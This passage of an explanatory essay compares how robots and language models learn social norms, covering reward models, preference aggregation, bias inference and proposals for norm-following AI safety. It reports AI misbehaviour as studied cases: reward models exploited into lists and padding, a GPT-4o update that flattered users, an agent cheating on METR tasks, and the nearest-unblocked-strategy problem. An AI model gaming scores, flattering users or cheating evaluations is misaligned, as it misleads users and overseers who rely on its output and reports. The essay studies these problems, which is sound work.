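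The models sometimes corrected themselves after getting a red X, but they learned little from the marks that others received or from people who followed the rule. Further training on the task barely improved this. A robot with the same weakness would have to get in people's way in Singapore before it learned to keep left, even in a hallway full of people doing so. Learning in a real hallway would be harder because annoyed pedestrians don't show a red X, though the model may already have read that people in Singapore keep left, which would help.

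EgoNormia mostly tests whether a model can weigh the purposes of norms against each other, and NormGym mostly tests whether it can pick up a local convention that has no purpose. A robot in the hospital corridor needs both abilities within the same few seconds. To test them together, researchers could show a model unlabeled clips from a German campus and a Singaporean one, ask which side to take in each, then send a hospital bed down the middle and ask again. ACME already contains recordings for the first part. Researchers would have to stage the scene with the bed, because a robot that is still learning shouldn't practice on real emergencies.

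## The same difficulties in language models and AI agents

A robot learns how to behave in a hallway by watching where people walk, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns norms mostly from text. Developers train it to continue passages from books, websites and forums, then train it further on judgments of its answers. An AI agent is a language model that also acts, for instance by running programs or sending messages. These systems also have to respect norms that nobody could list in full, and their developers face the same difficulties as roboticists, some milder and some worse.

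### Text, ratings and published rules

Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives a language model broad knowledge of how people behave. The text it learns from also records what people think of each other's behavior. A forum complaint about a colleague who keeps walking through other people's conversations expresses what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, which Vulcan's counts could never contain. A language model therefore has a better chance than Vulcan of telling a norm from a habit, since people write angry posts about queue jumpers and hardly any about walkers who cut across corners. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, counts on something like this. *Claude's constitution* (2026) applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to the model because the company expects its reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

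But people also write insults, scams and bad advice, and a model that has only learned to continue text will continue those too. Developers therefore have a person or another AI model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) explains, a second network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Under the usual rule, which Wang and colleagues also used for clips of their robot, an answer that scores one point higher is expected to win 73% of comparisons.

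Finally, developers train the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the result as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to request x, r is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly the score counts. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential is the same as in the Freiburg wheelchair's model of pedestrians, but here it is multiplied by the starting model's probability. Suppose β is 1 and one of two possible answers scores a point higher than the other. If the starting model gave both equally often, the trained model gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. If the starting model gave that answer only 10% of the time, training raises that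 to 23%. The starting model's preferences persist unless the differences in reward are large enough to outweigh them.

Developers also publish rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says an update on August 18, 2026, covered how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and what relational interaction is appropriate with teenagers.

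Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution, released in January 2026. Azar's (2026) *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers. The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, with a few hard limits such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. *Claude's new constitution* argues that training is more likely to produce good values when Anthropic explains the reasons behind its intentions. Arnold and Scheutz likewise wanted robots to learn the spirit of a norm along with the rule.

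Developers have written down how they want language models to behave, but nobody has written such a document for walking in a hallway. Outsiders can read the developers' documents and object to them, much as a store manager could have deleted the rule about baskets from Scheutz and Little's list. But a document changes a model's behavior only through training, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, so reading the document does not show what the model learned.

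### Reward models that disagree about new answers

Just as several sets of weights could explain the same walks in the Freiburg method, several reward models can explain the same ratings. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random starting values and in which sample of the text they saw. They then trained each copy five times on the same ratings, again changing only the randomness, which gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. One task was judging how helpful a chatbot's answers were, and another was judging summaries of Reddit posts.

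The 25 models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those they had trained on. At the largest size, they agreed with the raters on about 71% of the summaries and 69% of the chatbot answers, with a spread of less than one percentage point. The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 new answers from a language model. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

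That alone might be harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. It is more worrying that reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answer much lower than the model that chose it did. Part of that gap arises because an answer is more likely to be chosen if the reward model happens to overrate it. But reward models that shared the chooser's pretraining run also overrated its choices, compared with models from other runs. All the models were trained on the same ratings, so the shared error must have come from pretraining.

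Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one request doesn't change how they compare, just as reward shaping left the pedestrian's walk unchanged. The rest causes harm when answers are unfamiliar. In the office with two routes, building work revealed the difference between two explanations that had fitted equally well. In language models, training has this effect without any outside change, because it pushes the model toward whatever scores well, including answers unlike any that the raters saw. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pairs of reward models agreed less and less as this training went on.

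Using several reward models together helped somewhat. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the untuned model. It scored the selected summaries higher 90% of the time when they were chosen by averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when all five came from one pretraining run, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used. The larger model was trained on the same ratings as the others, so it may make the same mistakes, and people did not score the results. The networks were also small by today's standards, with at most 3 billion parameters.

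Later work found the same dependence on pretraining in larger models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Even reward models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently. One developer trained two of the models on the same ratings. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love," and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom."

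Christian and colleagues then tried 54 variations of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with different values. Reward models built on Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. The researchers also trained their own pairs with identical settings. In one pair, the difference shrank at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With around 100,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small, but the gap for a third family, Qwen, did not close. In another group's models, the gap remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that group's method deliberately preserves more of the starting model.

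These results concern one-word answers, so it's unclear how much they would change a chatbot's advice about, say, whether to leave a job. Still, they show that pretraining shapes a reward model's judgments where the ratings don't settle them. The Freiburg designers chose five features by hand, while a language model learns thousands in pretraining. That's mostly an advantage, since nobody has to think of puddles in advance, but nobody chose these features and hardly anyone knows what they are.

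Written rules can narrow the choice. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes reward rubrics, in which developers list the properties they want, score an answer on each, and combine the scores. This resembles a return to hand-picked features and has some of the same problems. For example, a rubric that rewards both thoroughness and detail may count length twice.

### What somebody wants and what somebody gets wrong

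Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models with ratings they took as correct, but raters make mistakes. For example, a rater may approve a confident but false answer because she has no time to check it. A reward model may then treat her approval as a preference for false answers, although she wanted a true answer and mistook this one for true.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone can't separate what a person wants from how she acts on it. The paper represents her wants as a reward function R and uses a planner p, which includes all her biases, to turn R into actions. Her observed policy is π = p(R). The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

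*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would say she wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give at least three other explanations that fit everything she does.

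| What she wants | How she chooses her actions |
|---|---|
| To finish on time and get enough sleep | She plans sensibly but underestimates how long writing takes |
| Nothing at all | She does exactly what she does, whatever she wants |
| To take each action that she in fact takes | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
| To miss the deadline and lose sleep | She plans as in the top row, but for the opposite of what she wants |

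The bottom row works because the reversals cancel out, so a person who pursues the opposite of the opposite of R behaves like one who pursues R. An AI system that had watched the student for years might therefore try to make her miss more deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, whatever the system does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

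A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurdities here, although it does in much of science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the student's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior. The empty explanation is that program plus a note that she wants nothing, so it is about as short as an explanation can get. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

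The weaker half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since biases are intricate and people disagree about what is rational. Critics reply that an intricate explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. One could also "explain" the history of the universe by a law stating that exactly those events happen, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. If the critics are right, the sensible explanation might be slightly simpler than the empty one. It would still be hard to distinguish from its reversed version, because the two differ by only two minus signs.

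Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Shah and colleagues tried to find out how modest those assumptions could be. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. To this they added either that she is fairly good at getting what she wants, or that the observer already knows what she wants in some situations. Either addition rules out the reversed explanation.

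They tried this on simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small reward nearby. Learning how the people planned gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned so imprecisely that it did worse overall than an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems need both learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. The experiment was done in 2019 in a toy world, so it is weak evidence about what a current language model could infer. The underlying worry still applies, though. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that any simple model of how people's preferences lead to their behavior will be wrong in practice.

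Language models have two advantages over the wheelchair here. First, they were trained on a great deal of text in which people discuss each other's mistakes, including those of students who underestimated the work a paper would take. The models have therefore probably absorbed some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must have. Second, a chatbot can ask what the user meant, whereas a robot has perhaps half a second before it must move aside.

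Two papers from October 2026 formalize the value of asking. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds with identical records of a person's past but different preferred actions. Any method that uses only the record must give the same answers in both worlds, so if it picks the right action 80% of the time in one, it does so at most 20% of the time in the other. Every such method is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. More records of the same kind don't help, but a reliable statement from the person or an intervention could immediately settle which action is right. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar result for users with confirmation bias, who see bad outcomes as good when they expected good ones. An assistant that only watches such users' choices can never be sure whether they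 like an option or misjudge it, but one that intervenes can usually find out within a limited number of rounds.

But "reliable" is a demanding condition. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Someone who has misjudged an answer may also be wrong about why she liked it.

### Scoring well with the judge

In the crowd simulators, robots could score well because simulated people always made way. A reward model also stands in for a person, and it has its own flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against their helpfulness reward models, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the rated data to roughly 50%. The raters had shown no preference for lists, which were equally common among the answers they preferred and those they rejected. In the summarizing task, raters slightly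 favored longer summaries, and training doubled the length. Models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

Averaging over five reward models didn't prevent any of this, because all five made the same kind of error. More recent work has not removed the problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) says in its summary of the field that ensembles make reward models more robust but leave blind spots that training can exploit.

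Real people can be exploited too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's explanation the following month, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

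This differs from simulator exploitation because the ratings came from real users, many of whom presumably did like being agreed with. The ratings accurately reflected what pleased people at that moment but were a misleading guide to what was good for them. It is as if the pushy robot had been driving through a real lobby where everybody stepped aside and nobody complained. Crowd researchers can hide a robot from simulated pedestrians so that it doesn't learn to rely on their politeness, but that remedy isn't available here because people have to see an answer to rate it.

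The case also shows that people who rated single answers could not see what testers noticed over a longer conversation, or at least could not express it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's later written guidance on false premises addresses part of this problem, since going along with a user's mistake is an easy way to please her.

Agents can exploit a score even when no person is involved. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't treat either figure as robust.

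The nearest parallel in robotics to an agent that cheats on a test is the robot that left the square, walked around the crowd and came back in at its destination. In both cases, the test accepted a result that its designers had not meant to accept. Li and Garcke's remedy was to put walls around the square, which is harder to do for agents because a computer on which an agent can write and run programs offers an unknown number of ways around a test. But cheating on a test breaks a norm that is written down everywhere, and a model trained on human text has certainly come across it. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for an agent that cheats, whereas a wheelchair that keeps left in Pittsburgh may not have learned the rule.

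### Adding up people who disagree

OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from a very large number of people with different tastes. When developers train one reward model on everyone's ratings, it has to combine those different preferences into a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking results. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

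They prove that the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs and a network flexible enough to fit them.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row of the table shows how often one answer wins.

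| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, so a model trained on these ratings will learn to give answer B, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. If C had not been among the answers, A would have scored highest, so a chatbot's choice between A and B can depend on a third answer that it will never give.

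B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Averaging the paths of drivers who passed a person on the left or the right produced a path that went through her. B is a better result than that, because a reward model that has to choose among whole answers at least chooses one that somebody wanted.

But raters can manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% who like A pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B wins only 40% of its comparisons with C, and its average win rate falls to 40%. C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Pedestrians recorded by a ceiling camera have no such incentive, since hardly any of them know that a robot is learning from them. Paid raters probably have little incentive either, but people who know that a chatbot learns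 from their feedback and care about how it discusses abortion might.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much an answer matters to each person. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for students from low-income families, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students are well off and gain one point each from an answer that leaves out the grant, while the other 20% lose 20 points each because they never hear about the money. That answer wins 80% of the comparisons, even though it leaves students 3.2 points worse off on average. The woman who was afraid of the robot dog needed so much room that she had a little influence on the average distance, but in a count of comparisons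 she would have had only one vote, like everyone else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem with a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor divides the raters. They tested the model on ratings from people who had judged either how helpful an answer was or how well it avoided harm. The method detected the conflict without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Some tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a chatbot exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Using a score near the low end of each answer's range made the reward model much less likely to favor the answers that such tricks produce.

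Another proposal is to stop pooling raters' preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model can't distinguish cases where all raters agree from cases where they are evenly split. That is a little too strong, because unanimous raters produce a large difference in score and evenly split ones produce none. But the pooled score can't distinguish an even split from general indifference. If half the raters love the first answer and hate the second, and the rest feel the opposite, both answers score the same, just as they would if nobody had a preference. The distinction matters because a chatbot can give either answer when people are indifferent, but should find out which kind of person is asking when they are split.

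Language models have an easier task here than robots, because a chatbot can give blunt advice to one user and gentle advice to another, while everyone in a corridor has to pass on the same side. The main obstacle is the cost of finding out what users prefer. According to the same paper, even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, for systems that billions of people could use.

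Personal settings don't help people who are affected but aren't asked. When a landlord has a chatbot write a letter that frightens a tenant into moving out, only the landlord rates the letter. Similarly, the delivery company set its robot to yield less without asking the pedestrians. Published rules can protect the tenant if the developer thought of her. Anyone can read them, unlike the setting on a robot's dial, but the developer still decides what they contain.

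### Which country's manners

A chatbot often has less information about where it is than a robot does. A sidewalk robot deployed in Singapore stays there, while a chatbot may get a question in English from Singapore, Ohio or Lagos. The model also has leanings of its own, as the words "Love" and "Freedom" suggest, and a chatbot that a company builds on Llama or Gemma inherits those leanings wherever the company's customers live. Where people draw the line between aims and mistakes also varies from place to place. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

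Researchers have often tested models' cultural leanings by giving them opinion surveys and comparing their answers with those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers changed with the format of the questions, and that agreeing with a culture on some issues did not predict agreeing with it on others. Prompting a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective gave erratic results. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. But a survey that asks each question in only one way still can't show whether a model has a leaning or merely reacted to the wording.

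NormGym tests what models do in simulated communities with hidden rules, instead of using surveys. The models' weak results suggest that they are better at recalling norms people have written about than at noticing norms people merely follow. Vulcan, by contrast, learned by watching which side of the corridor people there used, but it did not learn that anyone would mind if it used the wrong side.

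A more informative test would ask for the same advice several times, changing only the country in some versions and only the wording in others. For example, a newcomer might ask how to greet her partner's grandparents in Osaka or in Madrid. The form of the greeting should change with the country, but it should be respectful in both. If rewording the question changed the advice about as much as switching from Japan to Spain did, the model would not be adapting to local norms.

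Language models can also strengthen the norms that later models learn, as Vulcan might have done if it had kept counting. When a chatbot answers half of all questions with a list, its users paste the lists into emails and websites, and developers train the next model on text from the web. If the chatbot gives millions of people the same idea of a polite refusal, that idea may appear throughout the next model's training text, with nothing to show how much of it came from the previous model.

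## Would an AI that follows human norms be safe?

A language model that overcame all these difficulties would know and follow human norms. Rohin Shah thinks this might make a powerful AI safe. He proposes that developers teach AI systems to infer and follow human norms, instead of trying to teach them human values well enough for the systems to pursue those values on their own.

He argues that norms should be easier than values for a machine to learn. People struggle to say what their values are, and it isn't clear that they have a definite set. Yet children learn without much trouble not to litter, not to take other people's things and what not to say in public. Researchers can also test a machine on norms today, because they already know many of them.

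Shah then divides the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do. Catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do, and norms are mostly about what to avoid.

It may be enough for each AI system to avoid mistakes so bad that nobody can build a better one, even if it doesn't do exactly what people want. In Shah's picture, people stay in charge and use AI systems as tools. If they later want a system to act on their values without supervision, they can take the time to work out those values first.

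Shah argues that following norms is easier than learning values and is plausibly enough to avoid catastrophe. He doesn't claim that it is easier than corrigibility, which means building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

The corridor results only partly support the first claim. In a few hours, Vulcan learned which side to drive on, but it would have learned to cut corners just as easily. Shah suggests that a machine could also infer norms from the state of a place. If a busy household has a clean carpet, people probably don't walk on it in muddy shoes. But a carpet may also be clean because nobody uses the room. Vulcan's corridor counts were ambiguous in the same way, since a zero could mean either that a behavior was forbidden or that nobody had thought of it.

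Robots did learn what not to do when a designer marked the violations, as with the penalty regions around oncoming walkers or the recordings of rude driving, but in each case somebody already knew the norm. Norms also require action, so a robot can break one by doing nothing. A robot that stops in a doorway keeps people from getting out, and the robot carrying linen had to move for the hospital bed.

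### What a contract leaves out

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield conjecture in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that any robust solution to the alignment problem will have to draw on a community's norms. Shah thinks that following norms may be sufficient to avoid catastrophe, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that reading norms is necessary for alignment. These claims are compatible, but either could be true without the other.

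They compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible circumstance, but nobody can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Contract writers can't foresee everything, find it too costly to cover everything they do foresee, and can't enforce terms that nobody can check. Designers of reward functions have the same problems, so incomplete reward functions are normal and mostly unavoidable.

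Their main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't cover vases either, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply these unwritten conditions, which lawyers call implied terms.

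A designer couldn't fix this by adding a rule about vases. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but people care a great deal if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a machine that can work out how any community would judge an action, rather than one with a particular community's norms built in. Children seem to have this ability early. Very young children spontaneously criticize somebody who breaks the rules of a game they have just learned.

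Economists who study contracts have found that a strong reward for what an employer can measure draws effort away from what she can't, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. Sometimes it is better to weaken the reward for the measurable part. This applies to crowd robots too, because a simulator can easily measure arrival time but not consideration. In the earlier toy calculation, a reward lost 10% of its value for every second of delay, and driving straight at people was the better strategy if people made way in more than about 96% of encounters. If the reward lost only 1% per second, that threshold would rise to about 99.6%.

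A machine that can predict when people will punish it can also predict when they won't. A box carrier who cared only about penalties would smash the vase whenever she could avoid the blame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize that fines and other outside penalties are hard to apply to machines, so they suggest an equivalent of guilt, in which the system reduces its own reward whenever it predicts that people would judge an action to be wrong. If it predicts what people would think if they knew about the action, the penalty applies even when no one is watching. But the system would still break the vase if the gain were larger than the penalty.

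### Arrows that must stay warm

A machine that tries to learn the purpose of each norm will have trouble with norms that seem to have none. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it doesn't directly benefit or harm anyone. In its example, which comes from ethnographers, men of the Awá people in Brazil spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke, and they keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, they hunted mostly with a shotgun and used nine of the 402 arrows they carried.

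An AI that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep only the steps that make arrows fly. The Awá would object, since they mock the one man who makes very long arrows with brightly colored feathers. Ethnographers report that he is also the only man who doesn't socialize with the village.

Keeping right in a corridor benefits the person coming the other way, so the rule isn't silly in this sense, even though the choice of side is arbitrary.

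Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people can learn from silly rules whether their neighbors still enforce the important ones. They simulated groups of 100 members, some of whom always punished violations while the rest never did. At each meeting, one member was the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another was a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 point if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not, so staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim had nothing at stake but still saw whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lost a little each time they showed that they were punishers.

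In one experiment, 60% of members were punishers. The researchers lowered members' confidence in that figure, so that they still guessed 60% but were only as sure as if they had seen two cases instead of fifty. When signals put little burden on members and nine in ten meetings involved a silly rule, about 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules first lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that members did better by leaving, groups with many silly rules also broke up sooner. If members were already confident about the share of punishers, silly rules had only drawbacks.

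All of this depends on the model's assumptions, including that members decide whether to stay based only on how many punishers they see. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Pointless rules are also useful in experiments, because a model can't have learned them in pretraining. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 such rules, including a requirement to write more than 400 words.

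Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI could make two mistakes. It might expect speeding rules to vary from place to place as much as dress codes do. When it can't follow every rule, it might cut back equally on all of them instead of giving up the silly ones first. They also ask what would happen if many machines joined a group and ignored its silly rules. People might then see fewer signs of whether anyone still enforces the important rules, but the researchers leave this question open.

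### Four agents in an apple orchard

A machine that learns norms has to decide which regularities in people's behavior are norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume everyone else follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If someone passes up something they would like, a norm may be the reason.

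Suppose an agent walks past apples in a neighbor's field. She would take them 60% of the time if there were no norm against it, and 2% of the time if there were one. Each time a learner sees her leave them, its odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 0.98/0.40, or 2.45. A learner that starts out 5% sure of the norm is 44% sure after seeing this three times and 97% sure after seven.

In the experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents gather apples beside a river whose pollution slowed the apples' growth. The experienced agents followed five norms, including that cleaners must clean the river and farmers must give them apples in return. The learner chose among 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods based on trial and error need millions.

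But it also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false norms were variants of real ones. Others came from coincidences, such as a rule that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, which the learner inferred because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. The learner was also only 40% sure that farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners, because farmers had to chase them to hand over the apples and often failed.

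In another experiment, six agents died one after another, and newcomers who knew none of the norms replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Few agents had each duty, so newcomers had few agents to learn it from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and often dropped a duty before completing it.

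This partly supports Shah, because prohibitions were easier to learn and pass on than duties. But the apples depended on somebody cleaning the river, and a community of machines that remembered only the prohibitions would break few rules while letting the river fill with dirt.

The experiment was also easier than navigating a corridor in several ways. The learner could see everything, the list of 68 possible norms included the true ones, and the agents it first watched shared them. Nobody punished violations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explain that this is because designers can often build compliance into a machine's goals.

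When three agents started with no norms, they tried out possible ones, watched each other and eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

### The nearest thing that no rule forbids

Suppose a capable system has a goal and a list of forbidden actions. If its best plan is forbidden, it will look for the next best one, which may be allowed but nearly as harmful. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.

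In *HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car gets more reward the faster it gets through a busy junction. Written rules cover the speed limit, right of way and safe speeds. If the car chooses a forbidden speed, the simulator substitutes the nearest permitted one. A network trained on simulated human drivers supplies the unwritten norms for speeding up and slowing down.

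| What the car followed | Time to cross | How it drove |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 21.7 to 22.5 seconds | Stopped for the car with right of way |
| Written rules only | 15 seconds | Accelerated abruptly so that it didn't have to wait |
| Learned norms only | 16 seconds | Started like a person, then crossed without stopping |
| Both | 22.5 seconds | Much like the simulated people |

The car with only written rules broke none of them, but Varys and colleagues describe it as an aggressive driver. The car with only learned norms was worse, because it could not tell an awkward start from a crash. With both, the car's driving did not differ significantly from that of the simulated people (p = 0.42). The evidence for the combination is narrow, though, because the simulated people and the safety rules came from the same traffic model.

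Shah points out that norms don't single out a best action, which makes them hard to fit into methods that maximize a reward. HAVA addresses this by giving the car a reputation between 0 and 1, which falls when the car breaks a norm and recovers slowly while it behaves. HAVA multiplies the car's reward by its reputation, so a car that has just cut somebody off gets little reward for its speed.

Whether a robot follows a norm depends a great deal on how quickly the system forgives violations. In a simpler test, a robot lost a point for each step and earned 100 for reaching a goal on the other side of a lawn, and the norm was to stay off the grass. When four well-behaved steps restored its reputation, the worst shortcut earned 86 points and the path around the lawn earned 67, because the robot had been forgiven by the time it reached the goal. With slower forgiveness, that shortcut no longer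 earned the most, but a milder one still earned more than going around. Staying off the grass earned the most only when recovery took nine steps. In the junction, too, the car drove like the simulated people only with the slowest forgiveness.

Shah said it was too early to tell how serious the nearest unblocked strategy problem would be. He expects systems to find unblocked strategies if the norms never change. He thinks it might be fine if the norms keep changing, but they would have to change as fast as the world does.

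That condition is hard to meet. Pedestrians and building managers can keep up with a wheelchair because the ways it can get around norms are few and easy to see. A system that generates a thousand plans an hour could find gaps in the norms faster than any community can notice them and object. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that giving models good judgment is more promising than giving them fixed rules, since judgment can, in principle, handle new situations. But this helps only if training produces sound judgment, and relying on norms was supposed to make it easier to settle whether it does.

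### Powers that nobody had when the norms formed

Norms also rest on assumptions about what people can do. One critic of Shah's proposal imagines a norm that lets everyone say whatever they like and encourages them to be interesting. This norm is harmless among people because nobody is interesting enough to do much damage. An AI with superhuman skill could follow it and be so interesting that people couldn't look away.

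In a corridor, people may glance at whoever walks by, and no norm requires them to forget the faces afterward, because they forget most of them anyway. A robot could look at people just as briefly and still remember every face for ten years. It couldn't learn from watching pedestrians whether they would mind being remembered that way.

Shah accepts that powerful AI will probably bring rapid changes in technology, which may require rapid changes in norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a system could cope by relying on learned rules in familiar situations, adjusting them in new ones, and working out new norms by agreement where that is feasible and worth the effort. This seems sensible, but somebody has to recognize that a situation is new, and that could be hard in the case of the robot with the long memory, because its corridor would be familiar.

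A more cautious system could treat anything no norm covers as forbidden, as Scheutz and Little's shopper did. It would rarely do anything terrible, but it couldn't do much that was new, and Shah's plan depends on AI systems that help people invent things. Developers would probably be tempted to relax the rule.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many social norms are oppressive and lead people to want things that are against their own interests. In the building where visitors always step aside for staff, even asking the visitors might not reveal a problem if they had come to think the norm was proper.

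For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, rather than follow a user's preferences or society's norms as they stand. Preferences change, conflict and depend on circumstances, and even a well-informed person may want something unacceptable. They propose that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on the standards. A narrow tool would meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

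They argue that current training already works somewhat like this. People who compare two chatbot answers usually judge how helpful or truthful the answers are, not which one they would personally like to receive. On this view, a delivery robot and a person's robotic wheelchair could reasonably have different standards for yielding because their roles differ.

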